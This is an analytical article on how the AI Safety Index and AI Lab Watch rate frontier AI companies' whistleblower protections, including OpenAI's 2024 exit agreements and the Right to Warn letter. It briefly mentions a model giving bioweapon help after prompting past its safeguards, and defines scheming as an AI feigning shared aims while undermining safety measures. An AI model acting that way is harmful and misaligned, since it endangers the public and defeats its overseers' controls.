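# How outside ratings grade frontier AI companies on whistleblower protection

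## Why whistleblower protection at AI companies came to be graded

The AI Safety Index is a report card on frontier AI companies, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the first edition in December 2024 and the fourth in July 2026. Zach Stein-Perlman created AI Lab Watch, a separate scorecard for the same companies. Both cover many safety practices, including how a company treats employees who report dangers.

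A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation. They may report it through an internal channel, such as a company hotline, a compliance officer or a board committee, or make an external disclosure to a regulator, a journalist or the public. Retaliation is punishment for reporting, and includes dismissal, demotion, lost pay and lawsuits.

Two kinds of contract term matter here and are easily confused. A confidentiality clause, usually part of a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), forbids a person to reveal the company's private information. A non-disparagement clause forbids a person to criticise the company, even with facts that are already public. An engineer bound only by a confidentiality clause can read her former employer's press releases and write an article calling the company reckless, but a non-disparagement clause would forbid that article.

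### The OpenAI exit agreements

Since at least 2017, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had asked departing employees to sign an agreement with confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. Adam Scholl and a co-author reproduced key passages in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. Signatories promised to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever" and to make no disparaging statement to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Anyone who broke the agreement became liable, without limit, for any damages OpenAI incurred.

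Former employees disagreed about how far this reached. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the reading of one provision in Scholl's post was too broad. Beth Barnes, who signed the agreement and later led research at the AI evaluation group METR, wrote that lawyers had since told her it was unlikely to be enforceable. The lawyers may well be right, but someone considering whether to publish a criticism has to decide before a court has ruled.

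OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign by threatening their equity. The company, then worth about $80 billion, paid its staff largely in ownership units that "vest" on a schedule, after which employees regard them as earned. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox obtained hundreds of pages of company documents, including a separation letter that told departing employees to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days. When employees asked for more time to find a lawyer, company representatives resisted and reminded one of them that not signing could affect their equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

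When one employee hired a lawyer and held out, OpenAI changed its approach and told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional events at which a private company lets people sell their units. He would still own his units on paper, but because OpenAI had no publicly traded stock, he would have almost no other way to sell them. The governing documents of the company that held OpenAI's equity gave it "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce to zero the holdings of anyone it dismissed, and similar discretion over who could sell.

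Daniel Kokotajlo announced his resignation from OpenAI in April 2024, after two years on its governance and safety teams, where he focused on forecasting. He refused to sign an exit agreement because he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he added that he wasn't yet sure what he would say. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group that supports whistleblowers in the industry, reconstructed the events in *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. On 11 May he confirmed in a LessWrong comment that the equity he expected to lose came to about 85% of his family's net worth, which news outlets later put at $1.7 million to $2 million. The confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining still limited what he could say.

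His refusal mattered for another reason. The agreement covered its own existence, so the people who had signed could not describe it.

Piper's first report appeared on 17 May, and according to AIWI, OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not take it from people who declined to sign. He wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

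Piper's second report, on 22 May, made that harder to accept. Altman had signed the equity company's incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, which contained the clawback powers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter with the 60-day condition. Kwon told staff that the provision went back to 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. Executives sometimes sign documents they haven't read closely, so the signatures don't prove that Altman knew, but OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked about the contradiction. In April 2025, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, told the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

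OpenAI changed the terms within the week. On 23 May it told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). By that account, nobody had lost vested units, including Kokotajlo. OpenAI also said it would remove the non-disparagement language from its exit papers and release former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had made the same promise in return.

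It is harder to establish how complete the release was. Scholl and his co-author estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and at the time of their post only five had publicly reported being free of the terms. The low count is weak evidence that OpenAI left people out, though. One former employee commented that the email lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on disclosing that the agreement existed, so they had kept quiet until the company gave permission. Some emails released the recipient from particular provisions, while in others OpenAI said only that it did not intend to enforce them. Barnes pointed out that the original agreement allowed changes only in a document that both sides had signed, which left the legal standing of an email unclear.

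In June 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, about the contracts. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made the complaint public on 13 July. In a letter to the commissioners, the whistleblowers alleged that staff had needed the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and had signed away the payments that federal law offers to whistleblowers. They also alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company's whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

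A promise never to enforce a clause would not necessarily have settled the matter, because the SEC treats a contract's wording as a possible violation even when the employer has taken no action against anyone, as Legal Dive explained. The SEC had recently fined the investment firm D.E. Shaw $10 million over confidentiality terms with no exception for SEC whistleblowers. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked Altman how many times since 2023 employees had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had allowed each request. An answer would have shown whether the consent rule had stopped anybody. AIWI found no public record of whether the SEC acted on the complaint.

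### The Right to Warn letter and the gap in the law

By then the argument was no longer only about one company's paperwork. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and Hilton. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

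The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has the relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those bodies or with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
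4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth is the most demanding. The signatories accepted that employees should try an adequate anonymous process first once one exists, but said that until then employees should remain free to go to the public.

Although laws against retaliation already existed, the signatories asked companies for promises because, as they correctly argued, ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI. There are statutes for particular industries and subjects, and some, like the one for railway workers, cover hazards,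 but there was none for AI. The most important law was section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, since most frontier companies are headquartered in California. It forbids retaliation against employees who report a violation of a law or regulation, either to the government or to someone with authority inside the company.

LawAI gives an example of what this leaves out. Suppose internal tests show that a model, after some prompting to get past its safeguards, gives very effective help to a person trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway, and a tester tells the government. Section 1102.5 does not protect the tester unless the release broke some law.

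A release that reckless might break some law, but an employee has to decide whether to report it before any disaster, when the illegality is at best uncertain. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, consider a similar case involving cyberattacks and concede that a prosecutor could perhaps win a conviction after a disaster, because some US criminal laws are very broad. Court-made doctrines against firing people for reasons contrary to public policy might also apply, but even a lawyer often can't predict whether they will. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* names New York as one of the states with broader protection than California's, though AIWI counts only a few states that cover substantial dangers to public health and safety.

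Contracts narrowed the protection again. US courts usually hold adults to what they sign, and although a judge may refuse to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, the prospect of a lawsuit is a deterrent by itself. So in 2024 an employee worried about a dangerous but lawful product depended heavily on what the employer had promised, and on whether it would keep the promise. (Legislatures have since closed part of the gap.)

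Lindsey Held, another OpenAI spokesperson, responded to the letter by saying the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Held also pointed to a 24-hour anonymous hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee. The hotline had been in place since April, about two months before the OpenAI signatories went public. Chandni Shah reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements*, that board members, including Altman, led the committee. Google did not respond to requests for comment.

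Some outsiders were instead unimpressed by how few specific allegations the signatories made. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pressed this point in a sceptical reading of the letter, which identifies no particular model or incident. But people with confidentiality obligations could hardly have given details without risking a breach, so one would expect the letter to be vague whether or not they had something serious to tell.

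### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have real reasons to keep secrets. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire away a rival's engineer and obtain the rival's algorithms, or even its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system). Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. Some disclosures could also be dangerous, since a public account of how a model helps with weapons could help people who want to build them. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against bills with whistleblower provisions, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

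These are good arguments against letting employees publish whatever they like, but they are much weaker against confidential reports to a regulator. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Here again, a danger that involves no suspected violation does not qualify. Trade secrecy also does not justify a non-disparagement clause, which applies even when the critic reveals nothing private.

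For the same reason, removing non-disparagement clauses achieves less than one might hope. In the discussion of the "canaries" post, Barnes ranked confidentiality agreements among the biggest deterrents to safety criticism, because any criticism based on something seen inside the company would breach them. She also listed pressures outside any contract, such as that a lab might become less keen to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for the critic's colleagues.

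### What outsiders could check

Outside raters can't observe most of those pressures, but they can read documents, and the events of 2024 suggested which ones. The first things to check are whether exit papers contain a non-disparagement clause and whether confidentiality clauses make exceptions for safety concerns and reports to government. Having an internal hotline is too low a bar, since OpenAI had one before the letter. A rater would also want to know whether staff can verify that the hotline is anonymous, and whether a report can reach the board or an independent body without passing through the managers it concerns.

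Protection from retaliation has to cover former employees, including their equity and their right to sell it. A rule against dismissal would not have helped the former employee whom OpenAI threatened to shut out of tender offers. The protection also has to cover reports of danger where no law has been broken, to avoid repeating the gap in the California statute.

None of this is possible if the policy is secret. When Wong cited OpenAI's whistleblower policy in July 2024, the public had only her description of it. The company did not post the text until that October.

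## How the two ratings turn evidence into a score

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine companies on 37 indicators, each covering one company practice. The indicators are grouped into six domains, and whistleblowing belongs to Governance and Accountability. The Institute's staff collect evidence on each indicator, and a panel of outside experts assigns the grades.

Most of the evidence is public, such as company policies, codes of conduct and press reports. To fill the gaps, the Institute emailed the nine companies a survey on 20 April 2026, and five replied. Sixteen of its 34 questions concerned whistleblowing, more than any other subject. One asked whether a company's employment or exit agreements contain confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. A company could answer that it has no such clauses,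 that they limit only public disclosure, that it has a written policy never to enforce them against safety disclosures, or that it does enforce them. Companies could skip questions, and the Institute publishes their answers.

On 3 June the Institute stopped collecting evidence and gave seven reviewers its grading sheets, which list the findings on each company by indicator. It assigned reviewers to domains that matched their expertise, and they gave every company one letter grade per domain. The scale is absolute, so all nine companies could in principle get the same grade. In governance, an A requires "strong whistleblowing, legal, and oversight systems", and an F means the company has no credible accountability framework. The Institute then converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, down to 0 for an F, with steps for plus and minus) and averaged them to get each company's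 domain grade. The overall grade is the average of the six domain scores.

### The three whistleblowing indicators

Whistleblowing supplies three of the four governance indicators. The other one covers the company's legal structure and mandate.

*Whistleblowing policy transparency* covers how much of the system an outsider can read. The Institute defines three tiers: nothing, fragments, or the full policy is public. Within the top tier, it also looks for a policy that doesn't send readers to internal documents they can't open, and for published results, such as how many reports the company received, what share were anonymous, how often people appealed, and whether employees trust the system. The Institute points to Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as large companies that are open about their whistleblowing systems.

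*Whistleblowing policy quality* is a score from 0 to 10 for the content of the policy. It is the only one of the three with a numeric score.

*Reporting culture and whistleblowing track record* concerns what has happened to people who spoke up. Reviewers read a short account of each company's known cases, leaks, safety-related departures, and use of non-disparagement clauses. Under the Institute's notes on best practice, a company should have at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible retaliation case in the past 24 months. Evidence from those 24 months should count twice as much as older evidence, to reward companies that reform.

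The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered whistleblower protection and non-disparagement agreements together in only one of its ten governance indicators, and had no policy quality score. For Google DeepMind, the evidence was listed as "No information available". For xAI, it was a survey answer saying that a safety adviser was still writing up the protections. All three current indicators were in place by the Winter 2025 edition.

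### Working out the policy quality score

The Future of Life Institute judges a whistleblowing policy on 29 items. It drew most of them from ISO 37002 (an international standard for whistleblowing systems), guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and the European Union's whistleblowing directive. It added items specific to AI, such as protection for people who report breaches of a safety framework (the company's published rules for handling severe risks from its models). AIWI supported the research. The Institute's staff, not the panel, rate each company from 0 to 10 on every item, and give a 0 where they find no information.

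The 29 items fall into five dimensions. The Institute averages the items within each dimension and then averages the five results, so the dimensions count equally.

Anthropic, for example, gets five 10s on reporting channels, a 9 for the range of people covered, a 7 for the range of reportable concerns, and a 0 for lacking a separate channel for reports about senior executives. That makes 66 points over eight items, or an average of 8.25. On protection from retaliation, it gets 49 points over seven items, or 7. It loses points there because it doesn't protect people who go to the media as a last resort or monitor for retaliation after an investigation ends. On investigations it averages 3, with 0s for acknowledging a report within seven days, giving feedback within three months, and allowing appeals. It scores 0 for system governance and 10 for AI-specific provisions. The average of the five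 category scores is 5.65, which the Institute reports as 5.7.

| Dimension | Items | Weight of one item | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels, access and coverage | 8 | 2.5% | 8.25 | 6.38 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 2.9% | 7.00 | 7.86 |
| Investigation | 5 | 4.0% | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| System governance and quality assurance | 5 | 4.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AI-specific provisions | 4 | 5.0% | 10.00 | 10.00 (printed as 9) |
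| **Policy quality score** | 29 | | 5.65 | 5.85 (printed as 5.6) |

Google's column contains an error. Its four AI-specific items are all listed as 10, but the Institute printed their average as 9 and gave Google 5.6 overall. If the items are right, Google's score should be 5.8, which would put it slightly ahead of Anthropic instead of slightly behind. If the 9 is right, at least one of the 10s is a misprint. Similarly, xAI's items work out to 1.2 but the printed figure is 1.0, and Mistral's work out to 0.1 but the printed figure is 0.5. Reviewers saw these wrong figures, but the errors don't automatically change a letter grade because reviewers treat the score as one piece of evidence among several.

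Because the dimensions are weighted equally, an item counts for more in a dimension with fewer items. One AI-specific item therefore counts twice as much as one item on reporting channels. The item on whether NDAs and non-disparagement clauses make an exception for safety concerns is worth only 2.9% of the score. If Anthropic scrapped its exception and fell from 9 to 0 on that item, its policy quality score would drop from 5.65 to 5.39. That seems a very small penalty for the kind of contract that started the controversy. None of the 29 items covers vested equity explicitly, although a rater could consider it under the broad item on prohibited forms of retaliation.

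The system governance dimension covers things like staff training, record keeping, deletion of old data and outside audits. Every company scored 0 on it except Meta, which got a 2 because of a single 10 for training. A 0 may only mean that a company hasn't disclosed its practices. Google, given its size, probably has rules on how long to keep investigation files but hasn't made them public. The dimension is a fifth of the total, so a company that scored 0 on it and 10 on everything else would get an 8.

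### How much of the overall grade this decides

Nobody outside the panel can tell exactly how much whistleblowing affects a company's overall grade. The Institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so a reviewer could ignore whistleblowing or base the entire governance grade on it. The Institute also publishes no separate whistleblowing grade and keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

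Governance is one of six domains, so whistleblowing can account for at most a sixth of the overall grade, about 17%. If reviewers weighted the four governance indicators equally, the three on whistleblowing would make up 12.5% of the overall grade. A company that went from an F to an A on all three, and changed nothing else, would then gain half a point overall. Neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart, so that is a little more than one step, such as from a C to a C+.

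On the same assumption, the figure for the December 2024 edition was a tenth of a sixth, or 1.7%. The Institute may therefore have made whistleblowing count for about seven times as much as before, but it is still a minor part of the grade. For a reader interested in whistleblowing, the grading sheets are more useful than the overall letter.

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman launched his scorecard on 30 April 2024, seventeen days before Vox first reported on OpenAI's exit agreements. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) describes the project as unfunded, unaffiliated with any organisation, and "just me". He was worried that powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so he listed things companies could do to make that less likely and scored them on whether they were doing them.

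By the count of one early commenter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, 30% of the points in the original site's internal governance category were for whistleblower policies and another 20% were for not using non-disparagement agreements. The Institute puts much less emphasis on these. With equal weights throughout, its item on NDA exceptions makes up 0.7% of its governance domain, though reviewers can also consider a company's use of such agreements under its track record.

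The commenter thought the emphasis was misplaced, saying that California already had many whistleblower protections and that the scorecard gave no credit for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee. The complaint about missing credit is reasonable, since those are standard safeguards in large companies. The point about existing protections is weaker, because California's law had a gap for dangers that were not illegal. The commenter also objected to giving points for voluntary commitments, which companies can easily break, and found the criteria too idiosyncratic to put much social pressure on anyone.

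Another reader wanted the site to also rate whether companies encourage or discourage whistleblowing. Stein-Perlman asked what a company could publish to show this, because he wanted criteria he could evaluate objectively. The reader suggested anonymous staff surveys about safety and financial rewards for whistleblowers.

By July 2025 Stein-Perlman had replaced the scorecard with a new one, which he had redone from scratch. AI Lab Watch (2025) then had seven categories:

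| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
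| **Weighted score** | | 27% | 21% | 17% |

Meta scored 5% overall, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. ("Scheming" here means that an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while working against their safety measures.)

The list no longer includes internal governance, and Stein-Perlman's descriptions of the seven categories don't mention whistleblowing or non-disparagement. The closest category, on sharing information, concerns what the company itself discloses about incidents and risks. Anthropic's lead in this version is therefore not evidence of how it treats employees who speak up. Stein-Perlman kept pages outside the scorecard on companies' commitments and on what he called their "integrity incidents".

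The site is also out of date. Stein-Perlman posted a notice that he had stopped maintaining it as of September 2025 and might return or hand it to someone else. He gave no reason. The Institute dates the last update to 15 September.

Readers of the new version mostly argued about its numbers. Announcing it in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. One reader asked why the site then had so many numbers. Another called it silly to score companies by guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers conveyed real information and were much better than any existing substitute. That is a fair defence of the ranking, but it doesn't really explain what a score of 37% means, and he acknowledged on the site that the scores and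 weights were "largely judgment calls".

### How far to trust the methods

Both raters depend on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved". Google, for example, has perhaps the best score in the table, even though its full whistleblowing policy isn't public. Its policy quality score rests largely on its survey answers and its code of conduct. The Institute did mark Google down for the lack of a public policy, giving it a 2 for accessibility, but accessibility is only one of 29 items.

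The Institute also says it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Missing information earns a 0 in the policy quality score, which gives companies a reason to publish, but in the track record it looks like a clean record. The Institute even lists a lack of public leaks as a sign of good practice, on the theory that such companies resolve problems internally, but a company where everybody was afraid to talk would also have no leaks. The grading sheet records no known incidents for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, and the reviewers disagreed about how to interpret that. Some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation.

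Old entries add to the problem. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), a sheet from the Winter 2025 edition, recorded no known incidents since the summer in its entry on Anthropic. The Institute reprinted that entry in July 2026 without adding anything. There may have been no new incidents, but a reviewer couldn't tell that from the sheet.

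A company may also have a good written policy that nobody uses. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a campaign post, describes interviews suggesting that many employees at frontier companies don't know, understand or trust their internal channels. The Institute accepts that a focus on documents may undervalue safety culture. In its best-practice notes, it asks for the sort of staff survey that would help, but it can't make companies run one.

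The Index uses a panel of reviewers, so it should be less vulnerable to one person's quirks than Stein-Perlman's rating, which he scored alone. If four reviewers grade a domain, the minimum in 2024, and one of them is a full letter too harsh, the domain score falls by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04. But Stein-Perlman published his weights, so a reader who disagrees with them can change them and recalculate the scores, which isn't possible with the Index.

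The Institute also doesn't explain its ratings on the 29 items, and some are puzzling. In 2024 it recorded that Anthropic's board received internal complaints about the company's responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of its safety framework. In 2026 it gave Anthropic a 0 on the item about having a separate channel for reports about senior executives. The policy may have changed, or the Institute may have decided that a channel for complaints about one officer was too narrow to count.

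The Institute also campaigns. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. One of the Index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement. Low grades also help the case for regulation, which the Institute makes in the conclusion of the 2026 edition. Some of the reviewers had taken positions too. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both on the first panel, had endorsed the Right to Warn letter six months earlier, and Russell was still a reviewer in 2026.

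To address concerns about bias, the Future of Life Institute leaves the grading to independent experts and publishes the evidence they use. According to its *AI Safety Index* (2024), the Institute chose mainly academics to reduce conflicts of interest, though its president, Max Tegmark, invited them. Bias is less of a worry for whistleblowing than for the Index as a whole, because the superintelligence indicator is in a different domain and most of the 29 items come from general standards unrelated to AI. Bias could still enter when staff decide which incidents to list and whether a clause deserves a 7 or a 9.

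## What grades the AI Safety Index has given

Anthropic has received the highest Governance and Accountability grade in all four editions of the AI Safety Index, and no other company has scored above a C+. The table also gives the policy quality scores, out of 10, from the two summer editions. The December 2024 edition had no such score. A dash means the edition did not cover the company.

| Company | Dec 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Policy quality, summer 2025 | Policy quality, summer 2026 |
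|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | A- | B- | B | 2.44 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | D+ | C- | C+ | C | 3.56 | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | D | C- | C- | 1.54 | 5.6 |
| Meta | D- | D- | D | D+ | 2.44 | 4.7 |
| xAI | F | C- | D | F | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | D+ | D | F | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | – | D+ | D | F | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D+ | D- | – | 0.5 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F | – | 0.5 |

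### Why the grades are hard to compare over time

The Future of Life Institute wants the Index to track companies from one edition to the next, but it has changed what goes into the governance grade. The December 2024 edition used ten governance indicators, including the board of directors, military applications and the terms of service. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) used five, one of which was lobbying on AI safety regulation. The *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) moved policy advocacy to a different domain, leaving the four governance indicators still in use.

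Removing lobbying from the grading probably mattered a lot. In summer 2025 the reviewers praised Anthropic and xAI for their positions on AI legislation and marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In the next edition, grades fell for Anthropic and xAI and rose for the other three, as one would expect if lobbying had been driving the grades. But other things had changed too. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had told the Institute more about their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI had turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, which the reviewers preferred to an ordinary for-profit.

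Some of the evidence was also out of date. The summer 2025 reviewers described xAI as a public benefit corporation, although they doubted that this did much for safety. xAI had given up that status in May 2024, but this became public only in August 2025, after the grades had come out. It is not known how much the mistake affected xAI's C-.

The panel has also changed. It has had six to eight members, and only David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have served on all four panels. Reviewers don't all grade every domain, so an outsider can't tell how many of those four graded governance each time. Changes in the panel may partly explain DeepSeek's fall from a D to an F in 2026. The Institute's entry on DeepSeek's whistleblowing record was identical in both editions, so the reviewers or their standards may have changed more than the company did.

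A change of one or two steps between editions therefore means little by itself. Comparisons within an edition are safer because the same reviewers saw the same kinds of evidence on every company, but they can still be misleading.

### How Anthropic got an A- without a public policy

In summer 2025, OpenAI was the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it had the highest policy quality score. Anthropic had published only a commitment in its safety framework and a comment on how far it had carried out that commitment. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 0 for the accessibility of its policy and 0 for protecting a reporter's identity, compared with 8 for OpenAI on each. Anthropic still received a higher grade for governance, an A- compared with OpenAI's C-.

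The reviewers' comments suggest that the A- had little to do with whistleblowing. They singled out Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and gradually gain the power to choose most of the board. They also credited Anthropic for partly endorsing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and for opposing a federal move to override state AI laws.

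OpenAI did worse on the same subjects. The reviewers thought its plan to move away from its original nonprofit structure would weaken its commitment to safety, and they lowered its grade because it had lobbied against AI regulation. They welcomed the published policy but considered publication a basic expectation in safety-critical industries. They also noted criticism of OpenAI's earlier exit agreements, which had required departing employees to stay silent to keep their vested equity.

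Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said in 2024 that non-disparagement clauses had also been standard in his company's severance agreements. He said the company had begun removing them and would not enforce them against former employees who raised safety concerns. The Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same score, a 7, on the item about exceptions to such agreements.

The reviewers almost certainly gave the three whistleblowing indicators less than equal weight in Anthropic's A-, which was an average of 3.7. If they had weighted all five indicators equally and given Anthropic an A+, worth 4.3, for both its structure and its lobbying, the whistleblowing indicators would have had to average 3.3, or a B+. That seems far too generous for a company with a policy score of 2.44 and no public whistleblowing policy.

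The rules allowed this, since reviewers choose their own weights. The A- may be a reasonable grade for Anthropic's governance as a whole, but it is not evidence of strong whistleblower protection. The Institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to publish a full policy "to match OpenAI's transparency standard".

### The policies in 2026

A year later, the four best policy scores were much higher and closer together. They ranged from 4.7 for Meta to 5.7 for Anthropic in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and no other company scored above 1.0.

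Much of the rise may reflect better disclosure. Google's score more than tripled after it described its policy in a survey. On provisions specific to AI, it averaged 0.5 in 2025 and scored 10 on each of those four items in 2026. Google may have rewritten its policy between the two ratings, but answering the questions for the first time would produce the same jump even if the policy hadn't changed.

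Google's unpublished policy scores higher than OpenAI's public one, which seems strange. OpenAI does better on reporting channels, averaging 8.4 to Google's 6.4, and on investigations, with 5.6 to 5.0. Google is slightly ahead on protection from retaliation, and both get 0 for system governance.

Google is ahead because of the AI-specific dimension, where OpenAI averages 5.5. OpenAI scores 0 for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies and 2 for protecting reports that the company has deceived evaluators, regulators or the public. With equal weights for the five dimensions, the gap between the two companies on this dimension is worth about 0.9 points overall, more than Google's entire lead.

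OpenAI's survey answers explain some of this. Asked which concerns its policy explicitly covers, OpenAI ticked four of the five options, leaving out misleading communications about AI capabilities. It also didn't tick former employees as people the policy protects from retaliation, which is surprising because its 2024 controversy was about people who had left.

In 2026, Google told the Institute only that nothing had changed since the previous year, and it skipped the whistleblowing questions. Its score therefore seems to be based on its answers to the Institute's previous survey.

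Publishing a policy may even lower a company's score, because readers can check the company's claims against the text. OpenAI answered that its policy fully protects disclosures to outsiders, which the survey defined to include journalists, but its note mentions only government agencies. The Institute gave OpenAI a 5 for protecting disclosures to the media. Google got a 10 on the same item, though nobody outside the company can read its policy. Google's policy may deserve the 10, but the score is much weaker evidence than a public document would be.

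The order of the top three doesn't mean much. The Institute gave OpenAI a 10 for anonymous two-way reporting in 2025 and a 0 in 2026, although OpenAI still described an anonymous channel with technical protections. The Institute doesn't explain the change. With a 10 on that item, OpenAI would have scored 5.6, matching Google's printed score.

The more useful finding is that all the companies are weak on what happens after somebody makes a report:

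- **Monitoring for retaliation:** All nine companies get a 0 for watching for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation ends. A manager who wants to punish an employee can wait for the case to close and write a bad performance review six months later.
- **Appeals:** Google gets a 5 for letting people appeal the outcome of an investigation. Everyone else gets a 0.
- **Effectiveness data:** All nine get a 0 for measuring things like how long investigations take, how many reports are anonymous and whether reporters are satisfied.
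- **Outside audit:** All nine get a 0 for having a third party regularly check the system.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute also rated ISO 37002, the international whistleblowing standard, on most of the same items. The standard got an 8 for monitoring and a 10 for effectiveness data, but a 4 for appeals and a 3 for outside certification. AI companies that lack appeals and audits are therefore not so far from ordinary good practice, but a lack of monitoring or effectiveness data is harder to excuse.

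Even these zeros call for some caution. In 2025 the Institute gave Anthropic a 7 for effectiveness data and an 8 for outside certification. In 2026 it gave both a 0, again without an explanation.

### Meta's policy and its conduct

Meta's score of 4.7 suggests a middling policy with some strengths. The Future of Life Institute gives it 10s for confidentiality, for offering several reporting channels and for protecting people who report in good faith. Meta's staff can read the full policy, and outsiders can read a summary in its code of conduct. Meta also said it was developing a procedure that would let employees report catastrophic AI risks anonymously. Those reports would ultimately go to an internal governance body, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. This could be awkward if a report were about a decision by the Chief AI Officer, and Meta gets a 0 on whether it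 has a separate channel for complaints about senior executives.

Meta has also been enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook and the author of the memoir *Careless People*. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. In 2026 her lawyer said he could not promote it either.

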